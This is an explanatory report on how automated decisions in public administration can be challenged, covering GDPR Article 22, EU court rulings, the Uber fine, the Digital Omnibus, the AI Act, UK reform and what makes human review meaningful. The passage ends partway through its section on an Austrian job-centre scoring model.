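# Human review of automated administrative decisions and the right to appeal

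## What is an automated administrative decision, and how can it be challenged?

An administrative decision is a ruling by a public body on one person's rights, money or duties, such as refusing a benefit, assessing a tax bill, issuing a speeding fine or setting the hours of home care a disabled person receives. Public bodies make these decisions in enormous numbers. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency makes around nine million a year just to determine the income figure used for sickness benefit and several other payments, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Determining the SGI* (2026). About 7.5 million of them carry over a figure from an earlier decision with limited checks, and the auditors found that accuracy falls significantly as that figure gets older.

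Governments turned to software early because they had so many decisions to make. Enqvist (2023), in *Striking the Balance*, dates the first automated processes in Swedish administration to the 1960s at the latest and the first fully automated ones to the 1970s. Software makes mistakes, as officials do, and the law gives the people affected several ways to object. How useful these are depends a good deal on what the software did in the case.

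### Three uses of software

In a solely automated decision, a system produces the result and no person has a real influence on it. In Sweden, for example, Enqvist reports that software investigates and makes the final decision in about 99 per cent of dental care subsidy cases. The general child allowance, a fixed sum for every child under 16, has run automatically since 1979. But the Social Insurance Agency leaves no benefit entirely to machines. Its systems interrupt the automatic process when data is missing or a case has a low reliability score.

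Decision support gives a score, a draft or a recommendation to an official, who formally decides. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most state benefits, uses a tool that matches the medical conditions in claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. An official then reviews the claim and decides whether to award the benefit. According to the department's figures in GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*, the tool has handled more than 780,000 cases since July 2020, saved 42,500 working hours and predicted correctly 87 per cent of the time. The time saved is a little over three minutes a case. If the 87 per cent rate held throughout, about 100,000 claims went to an official with a wrong match.

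The department rates the tool's risk of bias as low because the model receives only the medical conditions and no personal details, The Independent reported. Anything else important about the claimant therefore has to reach the official some other way. Sweden's SAMU system plays a more direct part in the judgement. According to *Svarta lådor och blinda fläckar* (2024), SAMU picks out the relevant information in medical certificates for officials who assess sickness or activity compensation, and an official in a hurry may read little else.

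Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Láncos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, cites work that traces it to outputs whose volume, complexity and speed often exceed what a person can handle.

In risk selection, software picks out people or claims for staff to check more closely, but it does not decide anyone's entitlement. On 19 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing an AI model that identifies claims for review under Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. These reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, check whether people are getting the right amount. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claim at risk of being incorrect may involve an overpayment, an underpayment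 or fraud. The DWP started the reviews in 2022 and had completed over a million by spring 2025, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

The DWP says that its staff will make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants, IBTimes UK reported. An internal assessment of an earlier DWP program for detecting welfare fraud had already found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", according to The Independent, which listed age, disability and nationality among the factors.

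Four weeks before news of the test, the department told Parliament that it does not use AI or machine-learning models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That answer and the news of the test can both be true, since a Targeted Case Review checks accuracy and only sometimes finds fraud. Selection for review is normally not an administrative decision, so the claimant has nothing to appeal until a member of staff cuts or stops the payment. The letter announcing that change may not include the reason the software selected the claim.

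### Rules, learned patterns and judgement

A rule-based system applies instructions that people wrote. Designers translate legislation into conditions such as "if the child is under 16, pay the custodian", and the same input always gives the same output. A machine-learned system uses patterns learned from data on past cases. The DWP has one that assesses the risk of each new request for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment before the department pays. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes it as a supervised classifier, which means that developers trained it on earlier examples with known labels.

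Rule-based and machine-learned systems go wrong in different ways. Enqvist points out that designers of rule-based systems usually fix the weight of each piece of evidence in advance, so a single inaccurate entry can lead directly to a wrong result. A wrong rule produces the same error in every case it applies to. A machine-learned system can tolerate some scattered errors in its training data, but it reproduces any bias that runs through the data as a whole. In 2023, Enqvist knew of no Swedish agency that used machine learning for formal, fully automated decisions against citizens or businesses. Agencies used it mainly for supplementary work such as fraud detection and guidance to staff. A fully automated refusal of a benefit in Sweden at that time would therefore probably have come from a long list of if–then statements.

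Laws also differ in how much judgement they require. The child allowance depends only on the child's age and who the custodian is, so the official has no choice to make. Other decisions need judgement, either because a criterion is vague or because the law gives the official discretion, meaning a choice between several lawful outcomes. Swedish sickness benefit depends on the claimant's capacity to work. The Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) concluded that this required a detailed individual assessment, and it automates only the steps before that assessment. A 2026 report by the inspectorate that oversees Swedish social insurance found the same obstacle across the system. According to the agency's reply, *Automatisering och AI i socialförsäkringen*, the report found that the way the rules are framed limits more extensive automation, as do a shortage of reliable digital information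 and the upkeep of old computer systems.

When a legislature adds discretion to a decision that had none, the software that automates the decision has to be updated. In 2022 a new Australian law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reported that nobody updated the predominantly automated system that enforced job seekers' obligations, and it went on wrongly freezing payments for over two years.

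### The unusual case

An unusual case has relevant facts that the rules, the form or the training data did not provide for. Even a simple case can be unusual. For example, some people live under threat, such as from a violent former partner, and the authorities keep their address out of the records that officials ordinarily see. Such a person has a home and may meet every condition for a benefit, but the address field in the application is empty.

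An official who knew that the claimant had left the address blank because they were in danger could sort this out with a phone call. Software handles the blank according to what its designers foresaw. If they wrote "no address, no entitlement", the system refuses this claimant and any others who leave the address blank. If they wrote "no address, stop", the case goes to a person. A machine-learned model has no instruction about blanks and treats this one like those in its training data. If most of those came from careless or dishonest applications, the claimant gets a high risk score.

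*Ny granskning av Migrationsverkets hantering av dröjsmålstalan*, a September 2025 ruling by Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO), describes how the Swedish Migration Agency automates some refusals. People who have waited six months for a decision on citizenship can demand one, and the agency then has four weeks to decide the application or refuse the demand. At the start of 2025 it had 88,800 open citizenship cases. Once the four weeks have passed, its system automatically refuses the demand and sends the refusal to the applicant's address in the population register. For people with protected personal data, staff prepare the decision by hand.

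The same agency had made no such arrangement for applicants who act through a representative. Automatic refusals could go only to the registered address, so in the case before JO the representative never received the letter. JO called this unacceptable and held that the limits of a case-management system do not justify it. The agency could already take cases with another kind of non-standard address out of the automatic process, which suggests that the difficulty lay more in foreseeing this exception than in handling it.

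Staff can be as inflexible as software. Sweden's public employment service told a man with a special postal address that it could not send his decision there, and failed to register the address despite repeated requests. The Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) criticised the service for this and for sending him to other organisations to solve the problem.

Unusual cases can also add up. If one in ten thousand of the nine million Swedish income decisions had a feature nobody had planned for, there would be 900 such cases a year.

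### Four routes of challenge

A person who thinks a decision is wrong can ask for human intervention under data protection law, ask the body that made the decision for an internal review, appeal to a tribunal or court, or complain to an ombudsman. These routes overlap, and national rules vary. Many countries require an internal review before an appeal, and an ombudsman will often expect the person to have complained to the body first.

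| Route | Who reviews | What they may examine | Can they replace the decision? | Does the result bind? | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | An official of the body that used the system, with authority to change the result | A solely automated decision and the person's objections to it | Yes | Yes, subject to appeal | Normally free |
| Internal review | An official of the same body, often a different one | The facts, the law and any use of discretion | Yes | Yes, subject to appeal | Usually free |
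| Tribunal or court | Independent judges or panel members | Tribunal: usually facts and law. Court: often only whether the decision was lawful | Tribunal: usually. Court: often it can only cancel the decision and send the case back | Yes | Varies: British benefit tribunals charge nothing, while courts may charge fees and order the loser to pay costs |
| Ombudsman | An independent official and staff | How the body handled the case | No | Usually not; the ombudsman recommends | Free |

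Suppose a woman with a protected address applies for help with her rent. The council's system treats the empty address field as proof that she does not live in the area and rejects her application.

Because no person took part in the decision, she can ask for human intervention under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main data protection law, or its British counterpart. For example, *The Right to Request a Review of an Automated Decision*, an undated notice from Tameside Council in England, gives people one month to ask for a fresh decision from someone senior enough to make it. They must send two proofs of identity, one of which must prove their address. Under rules like these, the woman would have to disclose the address she is hiding to overturn a refusal that arose because she hides it. If an official had properly considered her application before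 the refusal, she normally could not use this route at all.

Internal review is available whether a person or a machine made the decision. Hungary's speeding fines are fully automated, and Láncos notes that each one must state this and tell the driver that the authority will review it in a full procedure on request. A reviewer at the woman's council could consider everything afresh and accept, for example, a letter from the police in place of an address. But the reviewer works for the body that refused her and may be looking at the same empty field. In *What if the computer is wrong?*, which arose from one man's dispute over visas for himself and his family, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman urged agencies to accept that an automated output could be wrong and to be ready to check it.

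That readiness can come late. A DWP program automatically approved landlords' requests for deductions from tenants' benefits, and a British tenant named Roberts disputed that he owed his landlord money. Officials considered his appeal to the department for three months and rejected it. They reversed their decision a few days later, when they learned that he was taking legal action, according to the news report *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful*.

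A tribunal is independent of the council. It can hear the woman explain the empty field and replace the refusal with its own decision, which the council must follow. But it decides only her case, so the council may leave the form unchanged. She also has to appeal before a deadline, which is usually counted from the date the decision was made or delivered. If the refusal went to an old address, most of that time may have passed before she hears of it.

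An ombudsman could ask why the form has no way to record a protected address, which an appeal about her rent may never address. In England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (21 015 177)* sets out the usual limits. The service is free and covers "maladministration" and "service failure", but the ombudsman also considers whether the fault harmed the complainant, and may decline to investigate. In that case, a woman had received a decision on her disabled parking badge that bore someone else's name. The ombudsman declined to investigate because the harm was not significant enough and another body was better placed to look into it.

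An ombudsman of this kind cannot award the rent money, but a recommendation or a well-chosen question may be enough to get a decision changed. In a case described in Ombudsman Western Australia's *Public housing waitlist application reinstated*, a housing authority withdrew a person's application for public housing and upheld that decision on appeal. The ombudsman found that the authority had followed its policy but had not considered further extenuating circumstances, and sent it the information. The applicant got their place on the waiting list back.

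## What does European data protection law forbid and guarantee?

Human intervention is the only one of the four routes that lawmakers designed specifically for automated decisions. Its main source is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. The GDPR binds every "controller", meaning an organisation, such as a benefits agency or a bank, that decides why and how it uses information about identifiable people. Police and prosecutors follow a separate directive when they deal with crime.

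Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions, with three exceptions, and limits the use of sensitive data in the decisions it allows. Its safeguards include the right to human intervention, but they apply to only two of the exceptions. Public bodies rely mostly on the other exception, which covers decisions that a law authorises.

### The rule, and what counts as a decision

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The rule covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work.

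The legal effect of an administrative decision is usually easy to show. A refusal of housing benefit, for example, has a legal effect because it settles what the person is entitled to. The police directive covers only "adverse" legal effects, but the wording of Article 22 has no such limit. Sweden's automatic grants of child allowance therefore appear to need an exception as much as automatic refusals do.

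It can be harder to tell who made a decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in SCHUFA (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data behind the score and delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice.

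The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The judges were worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender could not explain it without knowing how it was calculated.

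The same division of labour exists inside public bodies. SCHUFA concerned contracts and two separate companies, so it does not settle how Article 22 applies to risk selection in a benefits agency. But if staff stop a payment almost every time the risk score is high, the Court's reasoning applies quite easily, and the agency could not avoid Article 22 by having an official formally make the final decision. It is much less clear that a score amounts to a decision when the agency uses it only to refer a file to someone who then investigates properly. The next section discusses how much that person has to do.

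### A ban, or a right that people have to invoke?

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22(1) is a ban or a right that people have to invoke. If it is a ban, a public body that automates decisions without a valid exception breaks the law from the first case, even if nobody objects. If it is a right, the body may continue until someone invokes it, which people will not do if they do not know that software decided their case.

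The wording favours the second reading. Article 22 refers to a "right" and appears among other rights that people have to exercise, such as access to their data. EU lawmakers could have written a ban if they had wanted one. The police directive, which they adopted on the same day in April 2016, requires member states to prohibit such decisions unless a law authorises them. Luca Tosoni, in *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions* (2021), argued that Article 22(1) is best understood as a right to object.

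On the other side, the article's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent, make little sense if it forbids nothing. A controller would hardly need consent in advance if it could automate decisions until the person objected. The EU's data protection regulators accordingly treated the article as a general prohibition in their joint guidelines.

In SCHUFA, the Court agreed with the regulators that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies without the individual having to invoke it. This ended the dispute in practice, although the wording that caused it is still in force.

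### The exception that public bodies use

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or member state law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

The exceptions for contract and consent are of little use to a benefits agency. It has no contract with claimants, and consent must be freely given, but someone who needs help with the rent cannot easily refuse. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, cast doubt on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly where the controller is a public authority. The remaining exception is for decisions authorised by law. Such a law must also lay down "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, and countries have written these laws in quite different ways.

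When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires the controller to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article lists no such safeguards for decisions authorised by law. A bank customer therefore has an express right under the GDPR, while a benefit claimant has to look for one in the national law that authorised the automated decision.

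The omission from Article 22(2)(b) looks deliberate, because the same lawmakers included the requirement in the police directive. There, a law that authorises automated decisions must provide "at least the right to obtain human intervention". On this reading, a national parliament may choose other measures, such as an ordinary appeal to a court, instead of human intervention by the agency.

Recital 71 supports applying the safeguards even to automated decisions authorised by law. It first gives examples of such decisions, including the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion, then states that the processing should "in any case" be subject to safeguards, among them human intervention, an explanation and a chance to challenge the result. A recital can guide interpretation but is not binding in the way an article is, so for several years the claimant's right had a rather weak legal basis.

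SCHUFA considerably strengthened the safeguards for automated decisions authorised by national law. The Court used recital 71 to specify the "suitable measures" that such a law must contain. They include sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors and correct inaccuracies, and protection against discrimination. They also include at least the rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision. These rights are nearly the same as those listed in Article 22(3), and the judgment applies them to decisions authorised by law.

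The passage is part of the Court's reasoning, not its formal answer, and the controller in the case was a private company. But national courts normally follow this kind of reasoning, and a law that gives people no way to reach a human would now be hard to defend. A government could still try to argue that an independent tribunal protects its citizens better than a second review by the same agency. The remaining gap is mostly practical. If the national law doesn't mention human intervention, a claimant has to know of a judgment about a German credit agency and persuade an official that it applies.

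If the woman with the protected address lives in a member state, her options depend on the law behind the refusal. If a law authorises the automated refusal and entitles her to a fresh examination by an official, as Hungary's rules do for speeding fines, she can request one. If a law authorises the refusal but has no suitable measures, the exception does not apply and the refusal is prohibited. It is also prohibited if no law authorises the automation. In either of these last two cases, she can argue that the authority should not have left her application to software, which is a better argument than a request for review.

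Article 12 of the GDPR requires the controller to act on requests under Article 22 free of charge and to report what it has done within one month. The controller can extend this deadline by two more months if requests are complex or numerous. Article 12 does not specify how thorough the official's examination must be.

### Sensitive data

Article 22(4) restricts all three exceptions. A solely automated decision may not be based on "special categories" of data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in both cases.

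Much of social security depends on health data. An agency that pays disability benefits can ordinarily process medical information under a provision for social security law, which is enough when an official reads a medical certificate. But Article 22(4) does not list that provision, so the agency needs a law that meets the stricter public-interest test if software reads the certificate and refuses the claim on its own.

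The limit may also apply to data that looks harmless. The Court of Justice held in a Lithuanian case in 2022 (C-184/20) that information can count as sensitive if it indirectly reveals something sensitive, for example when a spouse's name discloses a person's sexual orientation. A machine-learned model that combines dozens of ordinary facts could come close to revealing such information without its designers intending it.

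### The right to an explanation

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot find out how the system reached it. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. This right covers all three types of permitted decision, including those authorised by law, which Article 22(3) leaves out.

The Court of Justice explained what the law requires in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the check. Dun & Bradstreet contested the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost. It still did not give her enough information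 to understand the result, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the court's decision. The customer challenged that refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court held that a controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the controller believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes access in such cases.

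This kind of explanation suits the unusual case well. The woman with the protected address would learn that her application would have passed if the address field had been filled in, which is what she needs to know to contest the refusal. The same duty applies to a machine-learned score in which dozens of factors interact, but the explanation would be harder to produce.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber, a company rather than a public body, €824,990,000, the largest known penalty for breaking Article 22. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators cooperate, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or because their customer reviews were too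 low. If the low reviews persisted, the systems shut the driver out permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed.

The case began when a French human rights league took complaints from 171 drivers in France to the French regulator. The file went to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The AP found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation and had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions, which implies that none of the exceptions applied. The EDPB dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, gives 2020 to 2022, and mentions unnecessary detours to raise the fare as one kind of suspected fraud.

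Uber called the fine disproportionate and strongly disagreed with the decision. It said that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions and that automated systems alone no longer close accounts permanently. Uber has appealed, and according to the EDPB summary dated 8 October 2026, there is no final court decision. Gore-Langton reported that only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States.

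The AP treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition, as the Court had in SCHUFA. That reading applies to public authorities as well as companies, but the size of the fine is specific to companies. A breach of Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and a benefits agency has no comparable turnover. Member states may also exempt their public authorities from fines altogether. A regulator can still order an authority to stop the processing, which would matter more than a fine to an agency with millions of automated decisions to make.

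### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes the changes that have received most of the attention: those to the definition of personal data, the rules on cookie banners and the use of personal data for AI training. The Commission also proposed to replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22.

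Its wording appears in the Council of the EU's working document *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a permission. A decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where the contract, legal authorisation or consent condition is met. The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract condition, so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

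The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty. Under the regulators' guidelines, automation is not necessary for a contract if other effective and less intrusive means exist. An employee can nearly always decide a loan application, though more slowly, so a lender could never be sure that the exception covered its software. Under the proposal, the exception could apply even if a human could also make the decision. The controller would still have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions.

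Critics saw the proposal as more than a clarification. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. The first objection overstates the change, because a rule that something may happen "only where" certain conditions are met still forbids it everywhere else, arguably more clearly than the present wording does. However, courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might read a list of permissions more generously. The second objection is stronger, at least for companies, because the looser contract condition would let them automate many decisions that now require consent or an employee's involvement.

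The Commission's proposed changes would have brought little benefit to a public body that relies on legal authorisation and none to its claimants, because they left the third paragraph as it was. That paragraph guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent, and it would still have referred to conditions in a second paragraph that no longer existed.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, did not accept the new structure. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes reopening these laws at all. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a February compromise that appeared to drop the change to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* argues that even with the most harmful proposals removed, the purpose of the package is still to reduce companies' obligations.

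Article 22 returned to the drafts in the spring in a milder form. The May compromise from the Council of the EU (2026) restored the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, repaired the numbering, and kept the limit on sensitive data. It removed the permission but kept the Commission's point about contracts, at least in a recital. Human intervention remained an express right only for decisions based on contract or consent. The governments were revising the article more than two years after SCHUFA, but they did not write the Court's reading into it.

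Supporters of reform were unhappy too. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argued that much of what remained of the Commission's reforms had been moved into recitals and EDPB guidance, which are not binding. Claimants who rely on recital 71 face the same problem.

Another change in the drafts could affect people who ask a public body for human intervention. Controllers may already refuse or charge for requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would count a request as excessive if the controller can show an abusive intention. One example in its recitals is a "deliberate intention to adversely affect and burden public authorities". The authority would have to prove this intention,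 which should protect claimants with a real grievance, but it might be able to refuse or charge for requests made as part of a campaign that encouraged thousands of people to demand human intervention on the same day.

The governments' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that there were late changes on trade secrets and the burden for small companies, but reports none on Article 22, so the summer's wording on automated decisions probably survived. White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position.

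The negotiations may take a while. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, Rijo reports, and the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Parliament expects to decide in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The heads of government had asked for agreement on all the pending packages before the end of 2026, but the negotiators will almost certainly miss that deadline. Until they finish, the 2016 text of Article 22 applies.

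### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses the same problem through product rules. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. A separate provision requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

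Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so Article 86 also covers decision support, where the claimant usually cannot use Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so after Dun & Bradstreet Austria it will matter mostly for decisions that are only partly automated.

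Both articles depend on the act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Most of the fully automated Swedish decisions described earlier probably fall outside this definition. Article 22 of the GDPR makes no such distinction, so a long list of if–then statements counts as "automated processing" just as a neural network does.

Lawmakers have also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council adopted an amending regulation on 29 June 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records, and Cornelißen notes that the new deadlines have been in force since July. For the listed uses, which include public benefits, Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by that date have more time, and public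 authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because lawmakers did not postpone the chapter it belongs to. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed to December 2027. A claimant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably face a dispute over whether the right exists yet.

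### Britain's replacement

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

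In Britain, the general prohibition on fully automated decisions no longer applies to most personal data. A controller no longer has to show that a contract, a law or the person's consent permits the automation, but it still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the data. The recently created basis for a list of "recognised legitimate interests" does not qualify. The older restrictions survive in modified form for sensitive data, so a fully automated refusal of a disability benefit on medical grounds still needs special justification.

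The safeguards, however, have become broader. For any significant, solely automated decision, the controller must have measures that inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This applies whether the decision rests on a contract, on consent or on a public body's legal powers. The one-month limit in Tameside Council's notice matches the previous British rules for decisions authorised by law, but the new articles set no such deadline.

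If the woman with the protected address lives in England, her council may now automate decisions about rent without a law that specifically allows it, provided it uses no sensitive data. The statute also explicitly gives her the right to have a person review the refusal, whereas a claimant in the EU still has to derive that right from national law, a recital and a judgment about credit scores.

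## When does a person's involvement count as a real review?

Whether the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on what the person in the process does. If an official properly examines every refusal before a benefits agency sends it out, the ban does not apply and the agency needs no special law for its software. If the official only clicks "confirm", the refusals are still solely automated and need an exception to be lawful.

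Agencies therefore have a good reason to put a person in the process but, because staff cost money, also to keep that person's role small.

### The European test

In joint guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that a controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a computer-generated profile without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

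The regulators also expect controllers to record in their data protection impact assessment how far people take part in a decision, and at what stage. The GDPR requires this study of risks before high-risk uses of personal data.

The relevant data can include facts that the software never had. For the woman with the protected address, this is the hardest part of the test to meet. If the official who checks her form cannot open another file or contact her, the review probably fails the test, even if the official is conscientious.

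The guidelines do not explain how an outsider could tell a real review from a token one.

### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tried to turn the test into questions that organisations can ask themselves. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final guidance in July. Both versions use four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The AP presented the draft as a tool and not a checklist because not every question suits every process, and no particular set of answers guarantees that a review is real.

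Under "human", the AP asks what a person can add to the software's work. Reviewers should be able to weigh circumstances that the software doesn't account for, correct its data and, if necessary, contact the person concerned. The AP's examples include a misplaced comma that makes an amount look like fraud and an address field left empty because the address is protected. If reviewers can't take such things into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. Reviewers should also understand, at least in general terms, how the software produces its results. The AP thinks this is usually feasible for rule-based systems and harder for machine-learned ones. It doesn't assume that more discretion is always better, since reviewers have their own biases.

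"Technology and design" covers what reviewers see on the screen. A risk score in red suggests guilt before anyone has opened the file, and a label such as "potential fraudster" can bias how a reviewer reads everything after it. A screen that offers only "yes" and "no" rules out the tailored solution that an official might have found without the software. If the system sorts people alphabetically by town, someone in Amsterdam may face further investigation more often than someone in Zoetermeer. To keep reviews from becoming routine, the AP suggests mixing in randomly chosen files, so that reviewers cannot assume every file was selected for a reason.

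The "process" heading covers how the work is organised. A person who only checks a finished result usually contributes less than one who uses the software's information to reach a conclusion, although a thorough check at the end can still be meaningful. Reviewers must be free to override the software in practice as well as on paper. They also need time, and the AP writes that the less they have, "the less meaningful the human intervention will be". It declines to set a minimum because "there is no ideal time unit" and the right amount depends on the context. It asks organisations how long reviewers usually take, how many cases they assess in a day, whether they have a daily quota, and how this compares with what is at stake for the person affected.

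The decision not to set a minimum review time is defensible, because five minutes would be too long for a mistyped date and too short for a disputed disability. But it leaves a claimant with no figure to cite when an official has approved 200 refusals in an afternoon.

Under "governance", the AP wants the organisation to keep responsibility for the outcome and not shift it onto individual reviewers. The AP also wants the organisation to train reviewers, involve them in the design and test whether their reviews work.

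Several respondents to the consultation asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) to define a "decision" and to explain when one significantly affects someone, according to the AP's *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The final guidance covers neither point. In the accompanying press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the AP promised separate work on significant effects. Respondents also pointed out that human insight protects dignity and makes exceptions to the rule possible. Some argued that meaningful review is impossible if nobody can explain the system.

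The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took a firmer position on lack of time between March and August. In its March draft guidance, lack of time only made a review less meaningful. The AP's *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025), an annex to a letter to the Dutch tax administration, cites the final guidance and states that a decision may count as solely automated, despite an employee's involvement, if time pressure or an unclear system hampers that employee.

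### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, that a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted that people had made the decisions.

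The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, holding that human involvement in these decisions had been little more than symbolic. No one from Uber had discussed the accusations with the drivers, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees in Kraków had. Even though the procedure required two people to agree, Uber lost because it could not show what they actually did. The court did not require the drivers to prove that nobody had looked at their cases.

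The ruling concerned a company, but its reasoning easily applies to an agency that relies on a second signature. The ruling came more than three years before the AP fined Uber over automatic suspensions.

### The Austrian job-centre score

In Austria the dispute was about advisers who would see a job seeker's score before deciding how to help them. The public employment service, the AMS, had commissioned a statistical model that estimated each person's chances of finding work from data such as age, sex, education, health limitations and previous employment. People with at least a 66 per cent chance of working for 90 days within the next seven months went into the top group. Those with less than a 25 per cent chance of working for 180 days within two years went into the bottom group. The AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support on those in between. Advisers could move a person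 to a different group.

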